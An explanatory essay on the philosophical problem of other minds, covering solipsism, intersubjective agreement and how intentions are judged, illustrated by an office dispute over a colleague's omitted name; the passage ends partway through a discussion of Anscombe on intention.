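# Judging what another mind intends: solipsism, intersubjective agreement and error

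## What it is to judge another's mind

The problem of other minds is how one person can know that other people have minds, and what they think, feel and intend. Nobody can inspect another person's intentions directly, so people go by what others do and say, and are sometimes wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, philosophers argued about the problem most around the middle of the twentieth century, then largely lost interest, and have recently returned to it, partly because psychologists and neuroscientists now study how people attribute mental states to one another. Courts face a practical version of the problem whenever guilt depends on what a defendant intended. People who build and investigate artificial intelligence systems also face a practical version.

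### Ann, Ben and the missing name

An ordinary office quarrel illustrates most of what makes it hard to judge another's mind. Ann circulates a report that she and Ben wrote, and Ben's name is not on it. Ben says she meant to slight him. Ann says she forgot. Two colleagues agree with Ben. A third thinks Ann wanted the credit and has not admitted this to herself. They all have the document and agree on what Ann did, but they disagree about what was going on in her mind when she sent it.

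Their accounts differ over four kinds of mental state. A *belief* is taking something to be so. Ben says Ann believed his name was missing when she sent the report, while Ann says she never thought about it. A *desire* is wanting something to be so, such as wanting Ben to look unimportant. An *intention* is being set on doing something, which differs from both wanting it and foreseeing it. Ann could want Ben to look unimportant for years without ever being set on doing anything about it. She could also notice the missing name at the last minute and send the report anyway because the deadline has come, expecting Ben to be hurt but not aiming to hurt him. A *motive* is what moves a person to act, usually a desire that explains why she formed her intention. Two people who agree that Ann left the name off on purpose can still disagree about whether she did it from spite or from ambition.

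Philosophers call belief, desire and intention *propositional attitudes*, because each takes a proposition as its object. Ann can believe that the report carries Ben's name, want it to carry his name, or intend to make sure that it does. The technical term for the way these attitudes are directed at something is "intentionality". Searle (1995) points out in *The Construction of Social Reality* that the term has no special connection with intending, since an intention to go to the movies is just one example of intentionality, and beliefs and desires are others.

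The third colleague's account does not contradict Ann's. Ann may really have forgotten, and she may have forgotten because she wanted the credit. If so, she had a desire and perhaps a motive. Whether she also had an intention depends on what an intention is, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about that. So even if everyone accepted that Ann was sincere, part of the quarrel would remain.

### Whether Ann has a mind, and what is in it

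One can ask whether Ann has a mind, what she intended when she sent the report, and how anyone could know either. The philosopher Anita Avramides distinguishes the *thick* problem, which is doubt about whether anyone else has a mind, from the *thin* problem, which is everyday doubt about what a particular person thinks or feels.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the two doubts to different stages of René Descartes's seventeenth-century method of doubting everything he could. Descartes began by observing that the senses sometimes deceive, and ended by supposing that an evil demon deceived him about the entire external world. Applied to other people, the first stage yields only the thin problem, that I am sometimes mistaken about what another person is thinking. The last stage yields the thick problem, that a demon or a mad scientist might have made everyone except me an automaton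 that moves much as I do but thinks nothing. In the passage that philosophers quote most often on the subject, which appears in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Other Minds*, Descartes looks out of a window at men crossing the street and asks whether he sees more than hats and coats that could conceal machines. The thin problem is much older. Avramides and another scholar, Tsouna, hold that it concerned the ancients.

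Ben has only a thin problem. His accusation and any suspicion that Ann is lying both require her to have a mind. Anil Gomes makes the general point about pretence in *Scepticism About Other Minds*. If Ann is only pretending to have forgotten, she must want the others to believe her and must think that saying she forgot will help. If she is not pretending, she has the state of mind that she seems to have. Either way, she has a mind. A sceptic who wants to raise the thick problem therefore has to replace the liar with something else, such as a robot or a philosophical "zombie", which behaves like a person but has no mental life.

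Until recently, philosophers gave little thought to how far an answer to the thick problem helps with the thin one. Natalie Duddington, whose lecture of 1918–19 is the subject of *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others' Minds* (2025), gives a reason to expect little help. She held that we perceive the presence of a mind immediately but often perceive nothing more about it. We are aware that the people we pass in the street are not "walking mannekins", and we hardly see more than that. If she is right, Ben can be entirely sure that Ann has a mind and have no idea why his name is missing. Some epistemologists hold that the problems are also independent in the other direction, so that a person can know what someone else thinks without first refuting the radical sceptic.

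Dan Zahavi, a philosopher who works on the phenomenological tradition, adds that in everyday life people also want to know *why* others think and feel as they do, and what it means to them. Ben wants to know this about Ann. If she convinced him that she had left his name off deliberately, but because a manager had told her to, he would be right about her intention but would have to revise his view of her motive.

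### Error and sources

Gomes distinguishes two ways a sceptic can make the question of how anyone could know another's mind look unanswerable. One, the *problem of error*, starts from the possibility of mistake. Suppose two situations look exactly alike to Ben. In both, Ann seems to have forgotten something, but she has forgotten it only in the good case, not in the bad one. The sceptic argues that because the cases seem the same to Ben, his evidence is the same in both, and so his belief that she forgot has the same standing in both. In the bad case he does not know that she forgot, since nobody can know what is false. The sceptic concludes that he does not know it in the good case either.

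Philosophers have contested each step before the conclusion except the one about falsehood. More important here, the argument applies beyond minds. It threatens knowledge of tables and chairs if the bad case is a hallucination, and knowledge of the past if the bad case is a world that came into existence five minutes ago, complete with everyone's apparent memories. Gomes provisionally concludes that this is a general problem about knowledge that one can also raise about minds. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others' Minds* agrees, arguing that knowledge does not require certainty and that parents can know their children have minds despite the bare logical possibility that sophisticated robots have replaced them.

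The *problem of sources* is more specific to minds. Gomes sets it out as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. If you know something, there is a means by which you know it.
2. There is no means by which one can know truths about another's mind.
3. We know truths about other people's minds.

The sceptic gives up the third claim. Most other philosophers give up the second and must then explain what the means is. The first seems unobjectionable, and J. L. Austin's observation that it is always appropriate to ask "How do you know?" when someone claims to know a thing supports it.

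The second claim is appealing because Ann usually knows what she thinks without consulting any evidence, and Ben cannot use her method to find out what she thinks. Even telepathy would not help him. A. J. Ayer argued that if Ben came to have Ann's experiences, they would then be his, and he would still have to find out about hers; in this respect, telepathy is "no better than the telephone". Ben is left with perception, inference and Ann's word, and philosophers have objected to all three. He seems to perceive only her behaviour, which seems too weak a basis for inferring her state of mind. And he must apparently already know that Ann has a mind before he can learn anything about it from what she says. Gomes, in *Testimony and Other Minds*, defends testimony as a basic source of knowledge of other minds against this last objection.

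The objection hardly matters in the office quarrel, since everyone there grants that Ann has a mind. Her colleagues have trouble taking her word because she has a reason to say she forgot whether or not she did. If the third colleague is right, she may also be honestly mistaken. The asymmetry has exceptions, since people sometimes learn about their own states of mind from others, as Austin noted.

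There may also be no single way we know other minds. Gomes observes that "knowledge of other minds", like "knowledge of cars", is defined by its subject, and what we know about a subject usually comes from many sources. If historians know whether Dadabhai Naoroji, the first British Asian member of parliament, regretted leaving mathematics for politics, they have inferred it from documents. A friend could have heard it from him over dinner. Ben, likewise, might piece together old emails or watch Ann's face when he confronts her, and a reason to doubt one method is not automatically a reason to doubt the other.

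### Kinds of solipsism

If the thick problem has no answer, the result is some form of solipsism. *Metaphysical solipsism* is the view that my mind is the only one that exists. *Epistemological solipsism* is the view that my mind is the only one I can know, though it does not deny that others exist. *Conceptual solipsism* is the view that my mind is the only one I can even think about. *Methodological solipsism*, despite its name, is a research policy of explaining what people do by their internal states, without reference to their surroundings.

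Reference works use the word "solipsism" on its own in different ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* begins with the metaphysical claim but rejects it as a definition, because the sole survivor of a nuclear war could correctly believe that his was the only mind left without being a solipsist. On that account, a true solipsist cannot make sense of the idea of thoughts other than his own, and by "pain" he understands "my pain". This conceptual solipsism threatens anyone who supposes that we each learn what a mental state is purely from our own case. If Ben had learned what an intention is only by noticing his own, it would be unclear what he could mean by ascribing one to Ann. Gomes's *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?* separates this conceptual problem from the problem of knowledge, and Thomas Nagel considered the conceptual problem the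 more interesting of the two.

If Ben were a metaphysical solipsist, he would have to say that Ann intended nothing. If he were an epistemological solipsist, he could allow that she may have intended a slight, but he would add that he can never know. If he were a conceptual solipsist, he could not even raise the thick problem, because to wonder whether Ann has a mind he must first be able to think of a mind that is hers. In all three cases, the agreement of his two colleagues could not support his complaint, because to count them as witnesses he must already credit them with minds.

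### Subjective, objective and intersubjective

If someone in the office says that the whole dispute is subjective, they are right in one sense of the word and wrong in another. Searle distinguishes an *ontological* sense, which concerns how a thing exists, from an *epistemic* sense, which concerns judgements. A pain is ontologically subjective because it exists only as some subject's pain, whereas a mountain exists whether or not anyone perceives it. A judgement is epistemically subjective when its truth depends on the attitudes and feelings of the people who make or hear it. Searle's example is "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens", which he contrasts with "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632".

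The two distinctions are independent. "Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney" is a subjective judgement about objective things. The pain reported in "I now have a pain in my lower back" is subjective in its mode of existence, but it is a fact that the speaker has it, whatever any observer thinks. Searle holds that all mental phenomena are ontologically subjective, so the same is true of intentions. If Ann had an intention, it could not have existed without her, but the claim that she had it is true or false regardless of what Ben or his colleagues believe.

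Ann's own later opinion does not settle the matter either. Searle allows for unconscious beliefs and desires, provided they are at least in principle accessible to consciousness. The third colleague's theory, that Ann wanted the credit at the time and sincerely denies it now, depends on this possibility. It makes sense only if her desire for the credit is distinct from her opinion about that desire.

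"Objective" can also mean that anyone can check the claim. Searle's wording tends to merge this with the epistemic sense. *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy* (Searle, 2014) describes epistemically objective claims as those that one can settle as a matter of fact. But a claim may be definitely true or false even if nobody can find out which. Suppose Ann sent the report in a rush, kept no drafts and now remembers nothing about it. She either noticed the missing name or did not, but perhaps no one will ever settle which. It is clearer to reserve "objective" for claims that no observer's opinion makes true, and to call a matter *intersubjective* when several observers can have access to it and compare their judgements. *Intersubjective agreement* then means that several observers reach the same judgement, as when the two colleagues side with Ben.

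| Statement | What it is about | Does an observer's opinion make it true? | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report that Ann sent lacks Ben's name | A document | No | Anyone who has a copy |
| Ann intended to leave Ben's name off | A state of Ann's | No | Others, through what she does and says; Ann, perhaps, by introspection |
| Leaving the name off was petty | An act | Yes, in Searle's epistemic sense | Nobody can settle it as a matter of fact |

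Ben's actual accusation, "She meant to slight me", belongs in both of the last two rows. It makes a claim about what Ann intended and assesses the omission as a slight. A colleague could accept the claim but dismiss the assessment.

Ben judges as the injured party and Ann as the accused, but that doesn't show that their judgments are mere opinions either. In *Searle vs Lawson*, Searle calls this inference a confusion. People make every statement from some point of view, including statements about when Rembrandt was born.

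Some facts do depend on what people collectively accept. A piece of paper is money only because people treat it as money, and an object is a screwdriver only because people made it or use it as one. Searle calls such features *observer-relative* and notes that claims about them can still be objective in the epistemic sense. It is not just an opinion, for example, that the thing in the toolbox is a screwdriver. Whether Ben counts as an author of the report is probably a fact of this kind, since it depends on the conventions of the office. But on Searle's view, mental states, conscious or unconscious, are *intrinsic* to the people who have them. Even if everyone in the office agreed that Ann had meant to leave Ben out, she might still have forgotten. Interpretivists, who tie what a person intends to the best interpretation of her behaviour, dispute the idea that an intention is an intrinsic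 state that exists independently of interpretation. But they need not think that the colleagues' agreement makes Ben right, because the interpretation most people in an office agree on may not be the best one.

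## The argument for epistemological solipsism and the replies to it

Ben assumes that Ann has a mind and wants to know what was in it when she sent the report. An epistemological solipsist in Ben's position would conclude that he could know neither thing. The argument for this conclusion is short:

1. I know my own mind directly. When I am in pain, or believe that today is Tuesday, I usually know it without consulting any evidence.
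2. I know about anyone else's mind only through behaviour, which includes what the person says.
3. Any behaviour could occur without the mental state that normally goes with it.
4. To know something, I must be able to rule out every possibility in which it is false.
5. So I know no mind except my own.

No great philosopher has been a solipsist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to inconsistency, because many philosophers from Descartes onwards have held views that lead to solipsism without accepting that conclusion.

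If my only evidence of another person's mental state is behaviour that could have occurred without it, then my evidence does not rule out that the state is absent, so I do not know that it is present. The claim that I know my own mind directly plays no part in this reasoning, but it exempts my mind from the doubt. Without it, the result would be scepticism about all minds, including mine.

The third premise covers both an actor who weeps without grief, which raises only the thin problem, and a zombie that would weep without feeling anything, which raises the thick one. A reply that answers the zombie case may therefore fail to answer the actor case, and Ben's dispute with Ann is only about the actor case.

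Better access to Ann's mind would not help Ben because, as Ayer noted of telepathy, any experience he came to share would be his own. According to an older entry on other minds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would need an experience that came to him labelled as Ann's. Even if he were "plugged in" to her mind, he would know directly that there was a pain, but not that anyone else was having it. Ayer contrasted this with our ignorance of the past. I missed the Great Fire of London only because of when I was born, whereas it is no accident that I am not someone else.

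The same entry adds that someone without direct knowledge may still have knowledge, and that it would take a further argument to show that direct knowledge is the best kind. So although Ben must go by what Ann does and says, this is a reason for scepticism only if his evidence must exclude every alternative.

### The demand to rule out every alternative

Many philosophers accept that they have only behaviour to go on and that it might mislead them, but they deny that behaviour must rule out every other possibility before it can support a belief. The traditional reply of this kind is the *argument from analogy*, which John Stuart Mill put forward in 1865. Mill observed that other people have bodies like his and show the acts and outward signs that he knew feelings caused in himself. He inferred that they have feelings too. For example, I might struggle with a problem, become frustrated and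 start to behave in a certain way. When I see someone else struggle and then behave like that, I infer that they are frustrated, although I cannot see their frustration.

Critics mostly object that this is a generalisation from a single case. Benham cites the philosopher John Dupré, who thinks that an induction from one observed person to billions hardly deserves to be called an argument, because someone who has observed only one case has no reason to think it typical. Ayer replied that he had observed many correlations between mental states and behaviour, though all of them were his own. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson explained in 1972 why this is not enough. Not everything I do goes with a mental state, so my observations support at most the conclusion that a good deal of human behaviour does. That could be true even if some of the people I meet had no mental states, and I need to show that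 each of them has some.

Hyslop and Jackson's own defence was that one case is enough if it can establish a causal connection, and they thought a person's own case can. Hyslop later decided that they had picked the wrong connection. To infer a mental state from Ann's behaviour, Ben must assume that like effects have like causes, which is not generally true, since her behaviour might have a purely physical cause. It is safer to assume that like causes have like effects. If states of Ben's brain cause his mental states, similar states of Ann's brain should cause similar mental states in her. This version of the argument is a better answer to the solipsist, but it is nearly useless in the office, where nobody can observe Ann's brain.

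Critics also object that it is logically impossible to check the conclusion. Hyslop and Jackson answered that a check could refute a conclusion as well as confirm it. The possibility of confirmation supports the argument only as much as the possibility of refutation weakens it, so the two cancel out. The objection is weaker against everyday judgements. If Ben infers that Ann is angry with him, he can at least see whether she avoids him for the rest of the week.

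Analogy may suit the thin problem better than the thick one. In the PhilArchive abstract of a 1977 paper, Richard Sikora argues that an inference to the existence of other minds must rely on a single case, the correlation of my mind with my body, while an inference about which sorts of experience go with which sorts of behaviour can rely on innumerable correlations. Ben, for example, has forgotten many things and knows how he behaves afterwards. But Ann may not be like him, and if he never forgets a colleague's name, he will find it hard to believe that she did.

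McGinn, in *Our Knowledge of Other Minds*, accepts this consequence. He thinks that we do reason from our own case. I know what my mental states incline me to do, I see someone else do it, and I attribute the corresponding state to them. McGinn offers this as a description of how we know other minds, not as an answer to the sceptic. He concedes that the generalisation is rash and that the same behaviour might go with a different mental state in someone else. He thinks this weakness in the method is why people so often make mistakes about each other. He also concludes that if another mind broke all the rules that connect mental states with behaviour in our own case, we could not know what was in it.

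A person who would rather not rely on their own case can treat other people's mental states as physicists treat electrons, as unseen things that explain what we see. This is *inference to the best explanation*, and it is probably the most popular reply among philosophers today. Robert Pargetter defended it in 1984. He thought the hypothesis that other people have minds like mine explained their behaviour more plausibly than three rivals: that God works them like puppets, that I am the only person whose mental states cause their behaviour, and that other people's mental states are entirely different in nature from mine.

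In *The Hypothesis of Other Minds*, Stemmer summarises Pargetter's objections to the argument from analogy and finds them convincing. The argument relies on one instance, nobody can check its conclusion, and it is reasonable only if the cases have enough relevant similarities and no relevant differences. Inference to the best explanation also reaches a conclusion that nobody can check, but it doesn't require this resemblance, so it can support beliefs about the minds of other species and of people who think or behave very differently from me.

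Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that the comparison with electrons fails. A physicist does not need to know anything about herself to posit an electron. But if I knew nothing of pain from my own case, I could infer from other people's behaviour at most that something inside them makes them wince, and I would have no reason to believe that it hurts. Melnyk concluded that the explanatory inference needs some support from analogy.

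His objection has more force for pain than for intention, because what matters about an intention may simply be what it leads a person to do. *Functionalists* take a similar view of mental states in general, distinguishing each by its typical causes and effects. If they are right about intention, Ben could posit an intention in Ann without knowing what it is like for her to have it. Hyslop denies that functionalism makes the thick problem any easier, because nobody can know that the theory is true of minds in general without already knowing that there are other minds.

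This reply bears on the thin problem, since Ben's two colleagues and the third are already arguing about the best explanation of the missing name. But it is less decisive there. The hypothesis that Ann has a mind has no serious competitor, whereas forgetfulness, spite and ambition all explain the missing name fairly well. The colleagues need to know a good deal more about Ann to choose among these explanations.

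Analogy and explanation both supply reasons that Ben could give if someone challenged him. *Externalists* about knowledge, such as Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske, think he can know what Ann feels without giving any reasons or being able to answer the radical sceptic, because whether he knows depends on how his belief is connected with the facts. According to the simplest version, *reliabilism*, he knows that she is annoyed if he formed the belief in a reliable way. Alvin Plantinga's version requires that his faculties be functioning properly in an appropriate environment. *Other Persons and Testimony* similarly assumes that beliefs about other people's mental states have warrant, sometimes enough for knowledge, and asks how they acquire it. If zombies are possible but none exist, an externalist can say that their mere possibility does not prevent anyone from knowing anything.

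An obvious difficulty is that Ben might know what Ann intended and have no way of telling that he knows. Suppose he and the third colleague are equally confident, but only one of them judges Ann reliably. An externalist will say that the reliable one may have knowledge, but this does not help either of them find out which one it is. The externalist's answer may be good enough against the solipsist, who claimed that such knowledge was impossible. For the thin problem, it replaces a philosophical question with an empirical one about how reliably people judge others and under what conditions.

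### The gap between behaviour and mind

The replies above treat behaviour as outward evidence from which we infer an inner state. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought this was a mistake. He distinguished the *symptoms* of a thing, which support a hypothesis about it, from the *criteria* for it, which are part of how we use the word. On a common reading, people learn the word "angry" by applying it to those who go red in the face, shout and gesticulate, so nobody needs to discover that such people tend to be angry. The behaviour still does not logically entail anger on this reading, whereas it would for a behaviourist, who identifies mental states with behaviour or dispositions to behave.

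Wright (1984), in *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, sets out what philosophers usually expect of criteria. A claim typically has several criteria, and anyone can observe whether the facts satisfy them. They are good evidence for the claim because of what the claim means, and they can give an observer knowledge that withstands sceptical challenge. But they are *defeasible*: the observer might always learn something else that undermines the claim. I might judge that a man is in pain because he is groaning and clutching his leg, and later learn that he was rehearsing a play.

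Wright doubts that criteria can have all these features at once. Suppose I know that the man is in pain. If I can access the fact that makes this true, it is unclear why I should rely on criteria instead. If I can't, everything would look the same to me whether I knew or not, and the sceptic can ask why it is reasonable to rely on criteria at all. Pointing to our convention of doing so does not answer the sceptic. In Wright's example, people could agree to treat January snowdrops as grounds for predicting a dry March, but their convention would be little better than a superstition.

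A defender of criteria might respond that being justified in calling someone angry consists only in seeing the right behaviour and knowing of nothing that undermines the judgement. Wright objects that this overlooks how assertions give other people information to act on. I therefore cannot justifiably tell you that Jones is in pain while fully expecting to find out tomorrow that he was pretending, whereas in chess I can justifiably advance a bishop while fully expecting to have to retreat it. If I make the assertion, I must expect that later evidence will not overturn it, and the sceptic can ask what justifies this expectation. On Wright's account, adopting criteria thus leaves a sceptical problem in place, but the problem becomes how to infer what later evidence will be like from the evidence available now, rather than how to infer the inner from the outer.

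This describes Ben's position rather well. By saying that Ann meant to slight him, he commits himself to expecting, for instance, that nobody will discover that a software fault removed his name. The theory of criteria does not help him decide how likely such a discovery is.

Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor attacked criteria for a different reason in 1965. As they understood the Wittgensteinian argument, if I can tell that someone is angry from his shouting, then either shouting is a criterion of anger or experience has shown me that the two go together. Chihara and Fodor objected that ascribing mental states could instead work like detecting particles that nobody can observe directly, which physicists justify by the simplicity, plausibility and predictive success of a whole system of explanation. They agreed with Wittgenstein's followers that a child does not learn about mental states by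 introspection. They suggested that part of what she learns, as she learns to talk, is how to explain what people do by what they think and feel.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chihara and Fodor's paper helped to turn philosophers against criteria, although some still complain that a purely explanatory view of mental states neglects their subjective side. They seem to have the stronger argument about judging intentions. Some behaviour is typical of pain or anger, but it is hard to think of any that is typical of intending a slight, and leaving a name off a report certainly isn't. If Ben's accusation is reasonable, it is because the intention fits with many other things he knows about Ann and the office.

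John McDowell also defends criteria, but he rejects the assumption that they are defeasible. In his view, a person who is pretending to be in pain only appears to satisfy the criteria for pain. When the pain is genuine, the behaviour expresses it, and an observer can "literally perceive" that the person is in pain without inferring it. McDowell admits that we make mistakes, but he denies that a mistake in one case reduces what we have in the others to mere evidence that would be the same whether or not the person was in pain. Either the behaviour I see is expressive or it only seems to be, and when it is expressive, I can know that the person is in pain. Philosophers call this kind of view *disjunctivism*.

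The difficulty is that genuine and sham behaviour may look exactly alike. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* raises this objection against McDowell and against Duncan Pritchard, who has defended a similar view. McDowell accepts the sceptic's premise that genuine and illusory experiences are indistinguishable, but rejects what the sceptic infers from it. His reason for rejecting the inference appears to conflict with the premise, and if so, he cannot consistently hold both. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a related objection to Søren Overgaard's claim that genuine anger can be visible. One can see genuine anger without seeing that it is genuine. Ben wants to know whether Ann's look of surprise is genuine, but a disjunctivist can tell him only that if it is, he may be able to see that she is surprised.

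Dretske's account of perception is less ambitious. He agreed that nobody can see another person's anger. But one can see *that* a metal rod is hot without seeing its heat, and *that* a man is wealthy without seeing his wealth. In the same way, Sally can see that Tom is angry if he would not look angry to her in those conditions unless he was. Dretske accepted that the same behaviour is not a reliable sign of anger in everyone or to everyone, so Tom's wife might see that he is angry when a stranger could not.

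Of all the perceptual accounts, Dretske's is the most clearly about the thin problem. He held that Sally can see that Tom is angry without knowing that solipsism is false, since we presuppose that other people have minds and do not know it. This is odd, because being angry entails having a mind, and one would expect Sally to be able to work out that Tom has one. Quassim Cassam tries to avoid this oddity by combining Dretske with McDowell. He agrees with Dretske that we see that someone is angry and do not see the anger itself, but he says that angry behaviour manifests the anger and is not just a reliable indicator of it. He concludes that Sally can know both that Tom is angry and that he has a mind. Someone who favours the argument from analogy will ask how Sally can treat what she sees as a display of anger without at some point relying on her own experience of being angry.

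Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which starts from lived experience, reached similar views earlier. Max Scheler wrote that we take ourselves to be directly acquainted with a person's joy in their laughter and their shame in their blushing. Edith Stein thought this made other people too transparent. She held that empathy is direct, like perception, but always leaves a gap between what I am aware of and what the other person is going through. Maurice Merleau-Ponty drew the same distinction, saying that another person lives through his grief and anger, while to me they are only displayed.

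These accounts are more convincing for emotions than for intentions, and their defenders do not claim that we can see every mental state. Joy, shame and anger show in the face. But if Ann intended anything when she sent the report, she did so alone at her desk, and Ben is trying to find out days later. He may see that she is embarrassed when he confronts her, but he will have to work out whether that is because she meant to leave his name off or because she forgot it.

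Ben can also ask Ann what she thinks, and Gomes points out that this is how we usually find out what people think. Philosophers have tended to dismiss testimony as a reply to the solipsist. Barry Stroud thought it would be ludicrous to say that we can know what a person feels by asking a good friend of theirs, because this explains one piece of knowledge about minds by appealing to another. As Gomes reconstructs the objection, Ben can learn from Ann's words only if he takes them to express thoughts, and to do that he must know that she is a thinker. Testimony therefore seems to presuppose the knowledge it is meant to provide.

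A reliabilist could reply that Ben need not know anything about Ann so long as trusting her is a reliable way of forming beliefs. But Gomes finds it odd that someone could ask a stranger the way to the station while remaining neutral on whether the stranger has a mind. He therefore prefers to accept the steps of the argument but deny that they establish the objection. Ben must know that Ann is a thinker, but the objection works only if he must know it *independently* of what she tells him, which the argument does not show. When I see a pig in the garden, I gain a reason to believe both that there is a pig there and that I am perceiving. Similarly, when Ann says that she is tired, Ben gains a reason to believe both that she is tired and that she has a mind.

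Gomes admits that some philosophers will find this circular, but he defends it on two grounds. What people say about their own mental states seems to reveal their minds, somewhat as sight reveals the world. And without such statements, it is hard to see how we could find out what other people hope for or imagine. He does not claim that testimony is our only source of knowledge about other minds, since we know something about the minds of infants, who cannot speak.

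If Gomes is right, one remark can answer both the thick and the thin question. But his reply is weakest on Ann's honesty, which is what Ben doubts. Gomes argues only that Ben needs no independent knowledge that Ann is a thinker. He leaves open whether a hearer must know other things independently, and the speaker's honesty might be one of them. The reply is also limited if, as is commonly held, a speaker can pass on only what she knows. In that case, if Ann wanted the credit but has never admitted it to herself, she cannot pass on that knowledge, however honest she is.

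### The starting point

The solipsist, like Mill, starts from the claim that I know my own mind directly, and then looks for a way to know other minds. Both assume that I can understand what pain or an intention is by attending to my own. Wittgenstein and several philosophers he influenced argue that this is impossible, and that anyone who starts there cannot escape solipsism.

Wittgenstein's *private language argument* concerns a language that only one person could ever understand. Suppose I name a sensation that nobody else could identify, even in principle. A week later I have another sensation and call it by the same name. If the name has a meaning, there must be a difference between using it correctly and merely thinking I am. But I can only go by how it seems to me. As Wittgenstein put it, "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so I can't get it right or wrong, and the name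 means nothing. If this is correct, nobody can have learned the meaning of "pain" purely by looking inward.

Philosophers still dispute the argument, and even if it succeeds, it does not show that other people exist. It requires only that someone else *could* check how I use my words, so a man who has spent his life alone on an island might still have a language. The argument also does not undermine everyone who infers that other minds exist. Functionalists, who understand mental states by their causes and effects, do not assume that we learn about them from our own case alone.

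A companion argument concerns the step from my own case to anyone else's. Wittgenstein remarked that it is "none too easy" to imagine someone else's pain on the model of my own, because I have to imagine a pain that I do not feel on the model of one that I do. He compared the reply that the other person has the same thing I have had to explaining "It is 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that the sun then has the same time as we do at 5 o'clock. The explanation uses the word "same" without saying what would count as the same in the new case. Norman Malcolm took this to be fatal to the argument from analogy, which Mill used to show that I can know about other minds. On Malcolm's view, if I learn what a mental state is only from my own, I cannot even form the thought that someone else has one, so Mill's answer to epistemological solipsism leads to conceptual solipsism.

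The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this difficulty into an argument against the starting point. If there were no conceptual connection between minds and bodies, I would find it as easy to suppose that a table is in pain as that a person is. But I can make no sense of a table in pain, and a cartoonist who wants to draw an angry table has to give it a human expression. So the bodily expression of anger must be part of what we mean by "anger". The example shows how closely we connect anger with its expression, but someone who believes the connection is only contingent could answer that it shows what people find easy to imagine, not what their words mean.

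P. F. Strawson argued for a similar conclusion from the way we ascribe mental states to ourselves. He held that I can ascribe an experience to myself only if I am prepared to ascribe experiences to others. Gareth Evans later made a more general point that helps to explain why. To think that Tom is angry, I must have an idea of being angry that I could also apply to other individuals. If my idea of anger applied only to me, I could not use it in a judgement about anyone, even myself. Strawson concluded that our basic concept is that of a *person*, to whom both mental and bodily descriptions apply, rather than that of a mind that happens to have a body. Donald Davidson went further and argued that thought itself depends on interaction with another creature in a shared world.

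One objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia takes from Wittgenstein himself, is that "I am in pain" does not ascribe anything to a particular person. I do not notice a pain and then work out whose it is. Saying that I am in pain is more like moaning. If so, the solipsist can use such sentences without distinguishing himself from anyone else. This is plausible for pain but less so for Ann's statement that she meant to include Ben, which is about what one particular member of the office intended last week.

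A more serious objection is that one can have a concept that applies to nothing. I could be ready to ascribe mental states to other people and be wrong every time. Strawson's defenders reply that, once we give up the idea of a gap between mind and behaviour, we experience what people do as already expressing their states of mind, and the sceptical question no longer arises. Some critics suspect that this is a form of behaviourism. The defenders deny it because they do not reduce mental states to behaviour and they distinguish expressive behaviour from mere movement.

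The arguments of Wittgenstein, Malcolm and Strawson would not settle Ben's question even if they were entirely correct. They concern what it takes to have the concept of an intention, and Ben, Ann and their colleagues all have that concept. At most, Ben can conclude from them that "intended" means the same when he says it of Ann as when she says it of herself, so he and Ann really are disagreeing.

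A more modest reason to question the starting point is that people know their own minds less well than the solipsist assumes, as psychological experiments suggest. This makes my position toward my own mind more like my position toward Ann's, but only by making me less sure of my own mind, without giving me any more reason to be sure of hers.

### What survives

According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, none of the proposed solutions to the problem has majority support. Melnyk thought a complete answer would probably have to combine more than one of them. None of the solutions, alone or combined, lets Ben rule out every way he could be wrong about Ann, so in that sense we cannot be certain of another person's intentions. In a more ordinary sense, we are often certain about what is going on in someone else, and Wittgenstein insisted that this happens "in countless cases".

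If knowledge requires strict certainty, the solipsist is right that I know no mind but my own, but this is less alarming than it sounds. Wright calls knowledge "something of a red herring" in discussions of scepticism, since losing it would not matter very much if we could keep reasonable belief. He takes more seriously the sceptical claim that we have no reason to believe anything about other people's minds. The solipsist's premises do not support that claim. They imply that Ann might lack a given intention however she behaves, but not that her behaviour never makes one intention more likely than another. The stronger conclusion requires a further premise, for example that present evidence is no guide to what later evidence will show, and that premise would count equally against weather forecasts. The solipsist's premises also do not show that there was no fact about what Ann intended, which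 would require a separate argument.

Ben might judge that Ann forgot his name, that she left it off to slight him, or that she left it off as a signal to a foreign spy. All three judgements fit the document, and he cannot rule any of them out beyond all possible doubt, but it would be absurd to treat them as equally good. If he finds an earlier draft from which Ann deleted his name by hand, it becomes harder to believe that she forgot, though she might have meant to put it back in another place. If he finds that the office template has dropped the second author's name from six other reports, it probably dropped his too.

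## What an intention is, in philosophy and in law

A draft showing that Ann had deleted Ben's name would count against her story that she forgot. Whether it would also show that she intended to slight him depends on what an intention is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the weak sense in which someone who reluctantly does her duty wants to do it. But a person can want something without intending it. For example, Ann can want all the credit and also want to stay friends with Ben, but if she believes she can't have both, it would, on most accounts, be irrational for her to intend both.

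Intending also resembles predicting. "I am going to leave Ben's name off" could express either, and it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not", which is one reason many philosophers think that people who intend to do something believe they will do it. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped most later work on the subject, distinguished the two with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Thompson 1998, *Intention*). If Ann predicts that she will forget Ben's name and then remembers it, her prediction was wrong. If she intends to leave it off and then types it from habit, the mistake is in what she did. Ben can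 see that his name is missing and wants to know whether Ann intended to leave it off. Her motive is a further question, since she could have had the same intention whether she acted from spite or on a manager's orders.

### Reasons, causes and plans

Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, when used to request the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent did not know she was doing the action. It still applies if she answers "for no particular reason", since people do some things idly but on purpose.

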